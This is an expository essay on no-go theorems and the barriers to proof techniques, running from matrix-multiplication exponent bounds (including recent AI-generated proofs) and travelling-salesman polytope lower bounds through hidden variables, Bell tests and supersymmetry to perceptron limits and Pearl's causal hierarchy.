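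Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam found a limit for the universal method in *Barriers for fast matrix multiplication from irreversibility* (2018). Alman independently reached the same kind of limit. The limit depends on how much of the original computation can be recovered. Averaged over many copies, a tensor takes r multiplications to compute and can supply at most s independent multiplications in return.

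1. Making m copies of the tensor costs about rᵐ multiplications.
2. Suppose the method turns these copies into the product of two N-by-N matrices.
3. Strassen showed that such a product can supply nearly N² independent multiplications.
4. The m copies can supply at most about sᵐ, so N² cannot be much larger than sᵐ.

The method uses rᵐ multiplications for matrices of size N, which gives an exponent of log(rᵐ)/log N. By step 4, this exponent is at least 2 log r/log s. If s equals r, this limit is 2, the best possible exponent. For the smallest Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, r is 3 and s is about 2.755, so the limit is about 2.168. Larger tensors in the family have higher limits.

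### Dropping the symmetry

The 2.3725 limit depended on how the standard analysis treats the three kinds of variables (the x's, the y's and the outputs). It sorts each kind into blocks and keeps only combinations that have no blocks in common. Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou realized that this was wasteful. In *Faster Matrix Multiplication via Asymmetric Hashing* (2022), they let several combinations share a block of one kind but kept the other two kinds separate. They divided the variables in each shared block among the combinations that used it. This left gaps in some of the matrix products, which they repaired by combining several damaged copies. Their bound was just below 2.3719.

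The 2014 theorem remained true because it covered only the symmetric analysis. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024) went further by treating all three kinds differently, and lowered the bound to 2.371339.

By then, much of the work was solving a huge optimization problem to find the best way to choose the blocks. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reformulated that problem and used machine learning to solve larger versions of it, which gave an exponent of 2.371177. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) reduced this to 2.37115924 in October. Thirty-six years of work on the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor had lowered the exponent by less than 0.005.

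### The bound of 9/4

In late September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is below 2.258. On 2 October it released another showing that ω is at most 9/4 (2.25), the best upper bound known. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved the 9/4 bound again for every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

Li traces the advance to an old difficulty with Strassen's tensor. In x₀yᵢ the index i behaves like the column number of a matrix, but in xᵢy₀ it behaves like a row number. This prevents the two parts from combining into one larger matrix product, so the laser method must discard much of the structure. If they could combine, q = 3 would immediately give a bound below 2.322.

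The new proof makes the parts combine when one takes many copies. It adds a polynomial multiplication to the computation, uses it to separate and align the parts, and recovers it at the end for reuse. The solar and galactic barriers do not cover this, because they apply only to methods that delete or rescale variables in a fixed list, and reusing the polynomial multiplication mixes the variables in more complicated ways. OpenAI's bound of 2.258 came from a Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, yet it is lower than 2.3078, the limit that Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had set for their class of methods.

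The universal barrier still applies to Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, so even the new trick could not use them to prove an exponent below about 2.168. For the 9/4 proof, OpenAI's model switched to a family of tensors that describe polynomial multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes 2*a* − 1 multiplications, and the result can supply at least *a* independent multiplications. The barrier's limit is therefore at most 2 log(2*a* − 1)/log *a*, which is about 2.10 for a million coefficients and approaches 2 as *a* grows. So the universal barrier puts no limit above 2 on the family as a whole.

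OpenAI's proof did not construct an algorithm, but Pass (2026) did in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. To multiply polynomials P₁, P₂ and so on by the same polynomial A, he multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. In a suitable sum of the results, the middle terms cancel, leaving AP₁ and a shifted copy of the last product. He can then recover the other products one by one, so c multiplications give c + 1 products. He also fits part of another product into the gap between the two left in the sum.

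The c multiplications thus give c + 2 useful results, though the polynomials have to be slightly longer. Repeating the construction in many variables gives exponents as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1))/log(1 + 2/c).

This is about 2.367 for c = 10 and 2.261 for c = 100, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. Pass's algorithm is useless in practice because it would save time only on enormous matrices.

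Within three weeks of OpenAI's proof, Amanov and colleagues had found a barrier for it too. They listed the proof's basic conversions and the rules for combining them, then gave every computation in the proof a score. A set of r independent multiplications scores r, and an n-by-n matrix product scores n^(9/4). None of the listed conversions can increase the score, so they can turn r multiplications into an n-by-n matrix product only if r is at least n^(9/4). Using fewer multiplications would require a conversion that increases the score.

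### The claim that no algorithm does better

On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page preprint claiming that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. This would be an impossibility theorem, ruling out every algorithm with a smaller exponent. Most researchers had expected ω to be 2, and the known lower bounds showed only that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least a constant multiple of n² multiplications.

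*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument, which starts with networks that test whether a list contains repeated entries. If a matrix multiplication algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, one could use it to compress many such networks together repeatedly, until they were smaller than a separate lower bound allows. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that this implies another surprising result: circuits that look for repeated entries would need to grow faster than the length of the list. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems were only linear.

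The evidence for the lower bound is much weaker than for the upper bound, which several researchers have proved again in their own ways. OpenAI says it has a Lean proof that ω equals 9/4, but Maier knew of no independent run of the checker or public assessment by a specialist by 30 November. The formal version also leaves out division, although that should not affect the exponent over infinite fields. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun makes the conflicting claim that ω is 2. At least one later paper, *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026), treats OpenAI's lower bound as an assumption.

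Maier suggests that a true exponent of 9/4 (2.25) would explain why progress stalled near 2.37. That seems doubtful, because the October proof showed that the methods caused the gap between 2.37 and 2.25. A true exponent of 9/4 would, however, make the limit of 2.168 irrelevant, since no algorithm could reach it.

### Linear programs for the travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. One can write a trip as a list of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each pair of cities. The entry is 1 if the trip goes directly between them and 0 otherwise. Each trip is then a point in a space with n(n − 1)/2 dimensions. The smallest convex shape containing all these points is the travelling salesman polytope, and its corners are the trips.

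A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. The length of a trip is such a sum, and its minimum over the polytope always occurs at a corner. Computers can solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, so a polynomial-size linear program for the polytope would solve the travelling salesman problem in polynomial time and prove that P = NP.

The polytope has exponentially many flat sides, and each needs its own inequality. But extra variables can sometimes make a description much shorter. For example, the condition |x₁| + … + |x_d| ≤ 1 is equivalent to 2ᵈ linear inequalities, one for each choice of signs. With extra variables y₁ to y_d, the same condition takes only 2d + 1 inequalities: −yᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for each i, and y₁ + … + y_d ≤ 1. For d = 20, that means 41 inequalities instead of 1,048,576.

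In the 1980s Ted Swart claimed to have proved P = NP with polynomial-size linear programs for the travelling salesman problem. The programs were so complicated that it was hard to find the mistake in each version. In 1988 Mihalis Yannakakis ruled out a whole class of such programs by proving that any symmetric linear program for the travelling salesman polytope (the convex hull of all tours) must be exponentially large. A program is symmetric if, for every renumbering of the cities, its extra variables can be rearranged so that the program stays the same. Swart's programs were symmetric, so they could not be correct.

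Yannakakis reasonably doubted that asymmetric programs would do much better, but he could not prove that they wouldn't. In 2010, however, Volker Kaibel, Kanstantsin Pashkovich and Dirk Oliver Theis showed that asymmetry can help with a related problem, choosing a small number of non-touching edges in a network. That problem has polynomial-size asymmetric programs but no polynomial-size symmetric ones.

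*Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization* (2011), by Samuel Fiorini and four colleagues, settled the question for the travelling salesman problem. The proof does not assume symmetry and starts with a simpler polytope. Each corner of this polytope corresponds to a subset b of a set of k objects, and each inequality used in the proof corresponds to a subset a of the same set. The slack, which is the difference between the two sides of the inequality at that corner, is (1 − m)², where m is the number of objects that a and b have in common.

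1. Suppose a linear program with r inequalities describes this polytope. Then every slack is a sum of r terms. Each term is one nonnegative number that depends only on a, times another that depends only on b.
2. The slack is zero when a and b have exactly one object in common, so all r terms must be zero there.
3. In a table with a row for each a and a column for each b, each term is therefore positive only on a grid of rows and columns that avoids all such pairs.
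4. There are 3ᵏ pairs with nothing in common, because each object can be in a, in b or in neither. Their slack is 1, so the r grids must cover all of them.
5. Kaibel and Stefan Weltge later showed that one grid can cover at most 2ᵏ of these pairs, so r is at least 1.5ᵏ.

For 100 objects, this is about 4 × 10¹⁷ inequalities. The travelling salesman polytope for a number of cities proportional to k² contains a copy of this structure, so any linear program for it must also be exponentially large, symmetric or not.

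Dropping the symmetry assumption overcame the limit for matrix multiplication but not for the travelling salesman problem. In matrix multiplication, it let Duan, Wu and Zhou use products that the standard analysis had thrown away. For the travelling salesman problem, the obstacle remained because it comes from the pattern of zeros in the slack table, which depends on the polytope and is the same for every linear program. Both original theorems had used symmetry to make a proof possible, so neither showed whether its limit would hold without it. Finding out took a better method in the first case and a stronger proof in the second.

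Researchers have since extended these lower bounds to still wider classes of programs. *On the H-Free Extension Complexity of the TSP* (2015) shows that the linear programs stay exponentially large even without some families of inequalities that practical solvers add while running. Semidefinite programs are a more powerful relative of linear programs, and *On the existence of 0/1 polytopes with high semidefinite extension complexity* (2013) notes that they can be exponentially stronger in some cases. James Lee, Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proved in 2015 that semidefinite programs also need more than polynomial size for the travelling salesman polytope.

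None of this proves that P ≠ NP, because an algorithm does not have to describe the whole polytope in one linear program. The matching problem, for example, is to pair up points in a network so that the links between them have the smallest total weight. Jack Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 1965, yet Thomas Rothvoß proved in 2014 that every linear program for its polytope is exponentially large.

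## No-go theorems in physics and their hidden assumptions

A no-go theorem in physics is a proof that no theory with certain properties can exist. Some of these properties are claims about nature, and others come from the mathematics that physicists use to describe it. Twice in the twentieth century, many physicists thought a no-go theorem had ended a line of research, but theories of the kind it seemed to forbid were possible. Both theorems were mathematically correct, but each relied on an assumption that those theories did not satisfy.

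### Von Neumann's proof about hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each measurement result. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives either +1 or −1. If an electron is certain to give +1 along the vertical, it is equally likely to give either result along the horizontal.

In classical physics, probabilities reflect missing information. Physicists use them for gases because nobody can track every molecule. Quantum probabilities might have a similar explanation if electrons had hidden variables, extra properties that determine every measurement result in advance but are missing from the quantum description.

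In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to exclude hidden variables. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, list its four assumptions:

1. Every physical quantity has an average value in any large collection of systems.
2. Averages add. The average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even if no experiment can measure R and S together.
3. Each quantity corresponds to an operator, the mathematical object that represents it in quantum theory, and functions of the quantity correspond to the same functions of the operator.
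4. Sums of quantities correspond to sums of operators.

Von Neumann derived a general formula for averages from these four assumptions. For electron spin, the formula means that every collection of electrons can be described by an arrow of length at most 1, and the average spin along any direction is the arrow's component in that direction. If all the electrons in a collection had the same hidden-variable values, they would all give the same result in any given direction, so every average would be +1 or −1. But an arrow has a component of 0 in any direction at right angles to it. No such collection can exist, so the four assumptions rule out hidden variables.

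### The additivity assumption

The second assumption is the problem. Let Z be an electron's spin along the vertical and X its spin along the horizontal. An experimenter can measure Z + X by tilting the device halfway between the two directions and multiplying the result by √2, which always gives about 1.41 or −1.41. Hidden variables would make Z and X each equal to +1 or −1, so their sum would be −2, 0 or 2. The values for a single electron therefore cannot add up in the way the assumption requires.

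The German philosopher Grete Hermann objected to this assumption in 1935. She accepted that averages add for any collection of systems in the same quantum state, because this follows from the quantum formula. But hidden variables would divide such a collection into smaller groups, and quantum mechanics does not imply that averages also add within each group. She argued that von Neumann's proof was circular because it assumed that no such variables existed.

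John Bell made the same objection independently in 1966. He also built a small hidden-variable model for one spin. In rough outline, each electron has a hidden number λ, chosen at random between −1 and 1. If the electron is certain to give +1 along the vertical, a measurement at an angle θ from the vertical gives +1 when cos θ is greater than λ, and −1 otherwise. The probability of +1 is then (1 + cos θ)/2, exactly as in quantum mechanics.

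For an electron with λ = 0.5, Z is +1 and X is −1, because the cosine of 90° is 0, which is less than λ. The cosine of 45° is about 0.71, which is greater than λ, so the tilted device gives +1. Z + X is therefore about 1.41, although the separate values add up to 0. Over all values of λ, Z averages 1, X averages 0 and Z + X averages 1. So the averages add over the whole collection, but not within any group of electrons that share the same λ. The model is a counterexample to von Neumann's argument because it has hidden variables and still reproduces the quantum predictions for one spin.

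### Bohm's theory and the dispute over what von Neumann claimed

In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that covered far more than one spin. Louis de Broglie had proposed an early version in 1926–27, several years before von Neumann's book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem*. In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. The theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics if the starting positions follow the usual quantum probabilities.

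Bohm explained that his theory escapes the proof because many measurement results depend on the apparatus as well as on the particle. Einstein pointed out that in Bohm's theory a particle with a fixed energy in a closed box is at rest, yet a physicist who opens the box and measures its momentum gets a nonzero result. Wolfgang Pauli and Werner Heisenberg disliked that the theory treated momentum differently from position. These were reasons to find the theory unattractive, but they did not show that it was inconsistent.

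Bell later called von Neumann's proof "foolish", but two philosophers of physics have defended it. Jeffrey Bub argued in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010) that Bell had misread it, and Dieks developed the case further in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018). According to Dieks, von Neumann claimed only that hidden variables could not fit into the operator framework of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say that causality was finished. On Bub and Dieks's reading, the second assumption also cannot be false, because it defines R + S for quantities that no experiment can measure together.

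Mermin and Schack reply that the fourth assumption already defines such sums, so the second is a further claim. The spin example supports them, because the tilted device gives Z + X a meaning without mentioning averages, and Bell's model shows that additivity can fail within a group. But Dieks seems right that von Neumann's conclusion was narrower than the one many physicists drew from it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to read von Neumann. *Hidden Variables* (2024) also defends his analysis.

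Later theorems by Andrew Gleason, by Bell, and by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker required additivity only for quantities that an experiment can measure together. A short version by David Mermin and Asher Peres uses nine quantities for a pair of spins, arranged in a three-by-three square. Each quantity can be +1 or −1, and an experimenter can measure the three quantities in any row or column together. Quantum mechanics predicts that the three results multiply to +1 in every row and in the first two columns, but to −1 in the last column. No fixed set of nine values can match these predictions, because the product of all nine would be +1 when calculated by rows and −1 by columns.

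But this proof assumes that a quantity has the same value whether one measures it with the rest of its row or the rest of its column. *Hidden Variables and Nonlocality in Quantum Mechanics* points out that Gleason's theorem and the Kochen–Specker theorem depend on the same kind of assumption. Bohm's theory is contextual, meaning that it rejects this assumption, so these stronger theorems do not exclude it either.

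### Bell's theorem

In Bohm's theory, when two particles share a quantum state, what happens to one can instantly affect the motion of the other, however far apart they are. Bell asked whether a better hidden-variable theory could avoid this, and in 1964 he proved that none could, given some further assumptions. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt later put the result into a form suited to experiments, known as the CHSH inequality.

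Suppose two distant laboratories each receive one particle from a pair. Each laboratory randomly chooses one of two measurements, numbered 0 and 1, and gets +1 or −1. Assume that hidden variables settle the results in advance, and that neither laboratory's result depends on the other's choice. The second assumption is called locality. Each pair of particles then carries four numbers: x₀ and x₁ for the first laboratory's two possible measurements, and y₀ and y₁ for the second's. Consider the combination

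x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ − x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁).

If y₀ and y₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. So the expression is always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs, S, cannot exceed 2.

Each trial reveals only one of the four products, because each laboratory makes only one measurement. But if the measurement choices are independent of the hidden variables, the trials for each product are a fair sample, and experimenters can estimate S by combining the four averages.

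If the hidden variables fix only probabilities, each of the four numbers becomes an average between −1 and 1, and the expression still lies between −2 and 2. In quantum mechanics, however, a suitable shared state and measurement directions make three of the products average about 0.71 and the fourth about −0.71. Because the expression subtracts the fourth product, S is 2√2, or about 2.83.

### The Delft experiment of 2015

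Experiments had measured values of S above 2 since the 1970s, but each left a loophole. In some, the laboratories were close enough for a signal to pass between them during a trial. In others, the detectors missed many particles, so the experimenters had to assume that the detected particles were typical.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes in one experiment. They placed two diamonds in laboratories 1,280 metres apart on the campus of Delft University of Technology and used the spin of one electron in each. Each electron emitted a photon, which travelled to a third laboratory between the two. A particular pattern of detections there signalled that the electrons shared the required quantum state. The team counted every trial that began with this signal, so they never had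 to discard one because a detector had missed a particle.

Light takes 4.27 millionths of a second to travel between the diamonds. Choosing a measurement at random and carrying it out took at most 4.18 millionths of a second, so no signal travelling at the speed of light could carry one side's choice to the other before the measurement there was finished.

The signals were rare, so the team collected only 245 trials in 220 hours. They found S = 2.42, with a standard deviation of 0.20. In 196 of the trials, or 80 per cent, the product of the two results had the sign that raises S. A local hidden-variable theory allows an average of at most 75 per cent, and quantum mechanics allows up to about 85 per cent.

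Even if the devices' behaviour could depend on earlier trials, a local theory would have had at most a 3.9 per cent chance of producing a result this extreme. That is fairly modest evidence on its own. But two other groups reported violations with photons within three months, according to *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), which also describes a second run at Delft. Together, these results are much harder to explain as luck.

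### What one can still deny

If S really does exceed 2, at least one premise of Bell's theorem is false. The experiments do not show which one, and there are several candidates:

- *Locality.* Bohm's theory gives this up. Its instant influences fit the measured results, although people cannot use them to send messages faster than light.
- *Independent choices.* Something in the past might have influenced both the hidden variables and the random choices. Hensen and colleagues ruled out theories in which the choices were already fixed up to 690 billionths of a second before the team recorded them, but no experiment can rule out every earlier cause.
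- *Single, final results.* The argument assumes that each measurement has one result. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the world.

Hensen and colleagues also list realism, the idea that physical properties exist before anyone observes them. Whether denying realism can save locality is disputed. For the shared state used at Delft, quantum mechanics predicts that measuring both spins along the same direction always gives opposite results. If neither measurement can affect the other, it is hard to see how this could happen unless the results were already settled.

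Two ordinary computers can reproduce the quantum results despite Bell's theorem if they exchange messages, because the messages violate the theorem's locality assumption. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that results like Bell's do not constrain someone who only wants to build a machine that imitates quantum statistics.

### The Coleman–Mandula theorem

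The second history concerns symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics the same. Spacetime symmetries include shifts in position or time, rotations, and switches to the viewpoint of an observer moving at constant velocity, and together they form the Poincaré group. Internal symmetries exchange one kind of particle for another. For example, the strong nuclear force acts almost identically on protons and neutrons, so exchanging them makes little difference to it.

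In the 1960s, physicists hoped to merge internal symmetries with the symmetries of spacetime. One reason was that an internal symmetry acting independently of spacetime would require the proton and neutron to have equal masses, but their masses differ slightly. A symmetry that combined the two kinds might explain the difference.

Another reason was that physicists had already grouped particles with different spins into one family. The family contained eight particles of spin 1/2, each with two possible orientations, and ten of spin 3/2, each with four, for a total of 56 states. But this grouping was not consistent with Einstein's relativity, and attempts to extend it failed.

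After several partial no-go theorems, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published a much more general one in 1967. It concerns the symmetries of scattering, in which particles collide and fly apart. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, sets out its five conditions, which are roughly these:

1. The symmetries include those of the Poincaré group.
2. All particles have positive energy, and only finitely many types have masses below any given value.
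3. The strength of scattering is an analytic function of energy and angle. An analytic function is so smooth that if it is zero throughout some range, it is zero everywhere.
4. At almost all energies, any two particles scatter.
5. The symmetries satisfy a technical condition that Coleman and Mandula themselves called "ugly".

Under the theorem, any further symmetries must then be internal, meaning they act independently of spacetime. They can therefore connect only particles with the same mass and spin.

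A simplified version of the reasoning shows why. When two particles collide, conservation of energy and momentum does not fix the angle at which they fly apart. Each continuous symmetry brings another conserved quantity. If a new symmetry were mixed with spacetime, its conserved quantity would depend on direction, and the particles could fly apart only at a few special angles. Scattering would be zero at all other angles, so by the third condition it would be zero at every angle, which contradicts the fourth condition.

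### How supersymmetry got round it

The theorem also relied on an unlisted assumption. Physicists describe continuous symmetries by generators, which correspond to very small changes. Coleman and Mandula took for granted that these generators form a Lie algebra, a structure built only on commutators. The commutator of two generators A and B, AB − BA, measures how much their order matters.

Supersymmetry adds generators that turn bosons, whose spin is a whole number, into fermions, whose spin is half of an odd number, and vice versa. These generators need anticommutators, AB + BA, as well as commutators, so they belong to a wider structure called a graded Lie algebra. Combining a suitable pair of them produces a shift in space and time, so supersymmetry is mixed with spacetime. The argument about angles doesn't exclude it, because supersymmetry relates the scattering of different types of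 particle instead of restricting the angle at which they fly apart.

The assumption about commutators was easy to miss. *Flavour and Higgs physics near the Fermi scale* (2013) notes that it seems to have no particular physical justification, unlike causality or locality.

Three groups independently developed supersymmetry between 1971 and 1974. Their original papers didn't mention the Coleman–Mandula theorem, because none of the groups was trying to combine internal and spacetime symmetries. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino, one of the groups, noticed the conflict later and explained it in a footnote to their second paper.

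In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius extended the theorem to graded Lie algebras. They proved that supersymmetry is the only new possibility under the other assumptions, as *Phenomenology of the Higgs at the hadron colliders* (2011) explains. Their theorem also covers only a limited class of algebras, and *Novel possible symmetries of $S$-matrix generated by $\mathbb{Z}_2^n$-graded Lie superalgebras* (2025) explores a wider one.

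Supersymmetry achieved only part of what physicists wanted in the 1960s. It connects particles with different spins, but if the symmetry is exact, those particles still have the same mass. The proton and neutron differ because they consist of different combinations of quarks, so explaining their difference did not require a new symmetry.

### Dardashti's "go theorems"

Dardashti, a philosopher of science, argues that physicists often misread no-go theorems. A typical theorem shows that a goal conflicts with a combination of physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, and the framework used in the proof. Sometimes the conflict is instead with a well-supported fact outside the proof. Logic alone does not determine which of these to give up. Physicists usually abandon the goal because the rest looks like established physics, but Dardashti thinks they should question the mathematics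 more, since experiments give little direct support for one mathematical structure over a more general one. He concludes that a no-go theorem is best read at first as a "go theorem", a guide to the assumptions worth changing.

The history of supersymmetry supports his point about mathematics. It offers less support for the idea that no-go theorems guide discovery, because the groups that found supersymmetry did not use the theorem as a guide. Haag, Łopuszański and Sohnius did, but only after others had found the way round it.

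The history of hidden variables fits his account better. Hermann identified the doubtful assumption within three years of von Neumann's proof, and de Broglie had already proposed the kind of theory that many people thought the proof excluded. Bell then learned from the failed proof by asking which assumptions Bohm's theory violated, and he found that the important one was locality.

Because of Bell's own theorem, however, few physicists now look for a local hidden-variable theory of the ordinary kind. The remaining ways around the theorem require them to deny something that most find hard to give up. Dardashti's account allows for this, since he expects a no-go theorem to become more convincing as people explore the alternatives and reject them. But his other examples are mostly theorems that physicists later got around, which shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

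A physical no-go theorem also differs from a barrier to a proof technique because its premises include claims about the physical world. Wantzel's theorem about doubling the cube does not depend on any such claims. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of Bell's theorem has to say which of these premises is false, and experiments can sometimes test the answer. The Delft team, for example, compared Bell's premises with the behaviour of electrons.

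Experiments cannot settle every such choice. Physicists can test supersymmetry by looking for the partner particles it predicts, and so far they have found none. But Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, so physicists have to choose between them on other grounds.

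## Limits on learning from data in perceptrons and causal inference

A program that learns from examples can fail because no adjustment lets it represent the right answer, or because the examples fit several answers equally well. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what perceptrons, an early type of neural network, can represent, and researchers later got past those limits with larger networks. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what one can learn about cause and effect from observations, and a larger network does not remove that limit.

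### The one-layer machine and XOR

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in 1957. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's training rule changes the weights slightly after each mistake. If some combination of weights and threshold classifies every example correctly, the rule will eventually find one.

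For some simple tasks there are none. XOR, short for "exclusive or", outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the weights are a and b, each row of the XOR table puts a requirement on them:

| x | y | XOR | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | a + b ≤ t |

Adding the two middle requirements gives a + b > 2t. The top row makes t at least 0, so 2t is at least t, and therefore a + b > t. This contradicts the bottom row, so no amount of training can succeed.

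### What Minsky and Papert proved

In their book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert studied a stronger machine. Its input is a picture made of black and white points. The machine computes features, each a yes-or-no fact about at most k of the points, and then compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The designer may choose any such features, and as many as they like.

One of their theorems concerns parity, which here means whether the number of black points is odd. XOR is parity for two points. For a picture with n points, at least one feature must depend on all n of them:

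1. Suppose a machine computes parity correctly. Rearranging the points does not change how many are black, so the machine is also correct for every rearrangement of a picture.
2. Average its weighted sum over all rearrangements. The average is still above the threshold when the number of black points, m, is odd, and not above it when m is even.
3. This average depends only on m. Because each feature depends on at most k points, the average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
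4. As m goes from 0 to n, the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k is at least n.

For a picture of 20 by 20 points, the machine would need a feature that depends on all 400.

Minsky and Papert also proved that no fixed k is enough to tell whether the black points of an arbitrarily large picture form a single connected piece. If each feature is confined to a small area, the reason is the same as for XOR. A picture can contain three long parallel lines, with the middle line joined at each end to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is connected exactly when the two ends differ, since otherwise one line remains separate. No feature depends on both ends, so the weighted sum is a contribution from the left end plus one from the right, plus a constant. The machine would have to compute XOR from such a sum, which is impossible.

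These theorems hold for every training method because they limit what the machine can represent. They do not cover machines with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert knew that such machines could compute parity, but nobody had a good way to train them. They conjectured, on intuition, that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this.

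### How multilayer networks evaded the limit

A network with one hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output, can compute the parity of n inputs using n hidden units. Hidden unit j outputs 1 if at least j of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds the outputs of the odd-numbered hidden units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If m inputs are 1, only the first m hidden units output 1, so the total is 1 when m is odd and 0 when m is even. Each hidden unit depends on every input, as the parity theorem requires.

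Finding such weights from examples was harder. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", meaning a lagging part that holds back a whole technology. With an all-or-nothing threshold, a tiny change to a hidden weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

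Backpropagation solves this by replacing the threshold with a smooth curve. It then works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Several researchers had developed versions of it by the 1970s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, backpropagation may fail to find correct weights even when they exist. But it worked well enough for networks to learn useful features that a designer would otherwise have had to supply, which refuted Minsky and Papert's conjecture without contradicting their theorems.

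### The book's part in the decline of neural networks

*Perceptrons* helped discourage American agencies from funding neural network research. But some researchers continued to work on neural networks throughout the 1970s, and those who left the field had other reasons too, including the lack of a training method. The popular story that the book stopped neural network research for more than a decade is therefore exaggerated.

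Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how the book *Perceptrons* got its reputation. According to the official history, the critics had shown that the neural network approach had to be abandoned. Olazaran argues that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules, was becoming an established field with its own funding and authority. Neural network researchers interpreted the same results in different ways, and the official history changed again after interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

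Papert (1988) complained that the standard history gave him a role in a "romantic story" about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. He admitted that he was not a neutral witness. Still, Olazaran's account fits the book, because its theorems gave no reason to abandon multilayer networks. Something else must have made the conjecture persuasive. The authors' standing probably helped, as von Neumann's may have helped his proof about hidden variables.

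### Two models with the same observations

Backpropagation can adjust a network until it fits the data, but the data may not contain the answer. Suppose two houses each have two lamps, X and Y. In one house, a coin flip decides whether X is on, and a sensor makes Y copy X. In the other, the coin flip controls both lamps directly. An observer in either house records both lamps on half of the time and both off the other half.

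Now somebody switches X on by hand. In the house with the sensor, Y equals 1 with probability 1. In the house where the coin controls both lamps, Y still follows the coin, so it equals 1 with probability 0.5.

Any method that uses only the observer's record must give the same answer for both houses, so it is wrong about at least one. The record still narrows the possibilities. X was already on half the time, always with Y, and switching on a lamp that is already on changes nothing. The probability that Y is on after X is switched on must therefore be at least 0.5, and the two houses are the extreme cases.

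### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three layers, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what one can predict from observations. Doing covers what happens after an intervention, such as switching on a lamp by hand. Imagining covers counterfactual questions about particular cases, such as whether a patient who died would have survived with a different treatment.

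*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three layers with a structural causal model, which gives each variable a rule that sets its value from other variables and random background factors. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

One of their examples shows how much observed outcomes can differ from the outcomes of intervening. In an imaginary population, 25 per cent of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70 per cent of the resistant patients survive and 30 per cent of the others. Physicians mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this population. As a result, 74 per cent of the patients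 who take the drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. But only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did.

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every structural causal model, the facts at each layer are not enough to answer every question at the layers above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. The exceptions occur only in the step from doing to imagining, not in the step from seeing to doing. The house with the sensor is one exception, because experiments there would settle every counterfactual question about the lamps.

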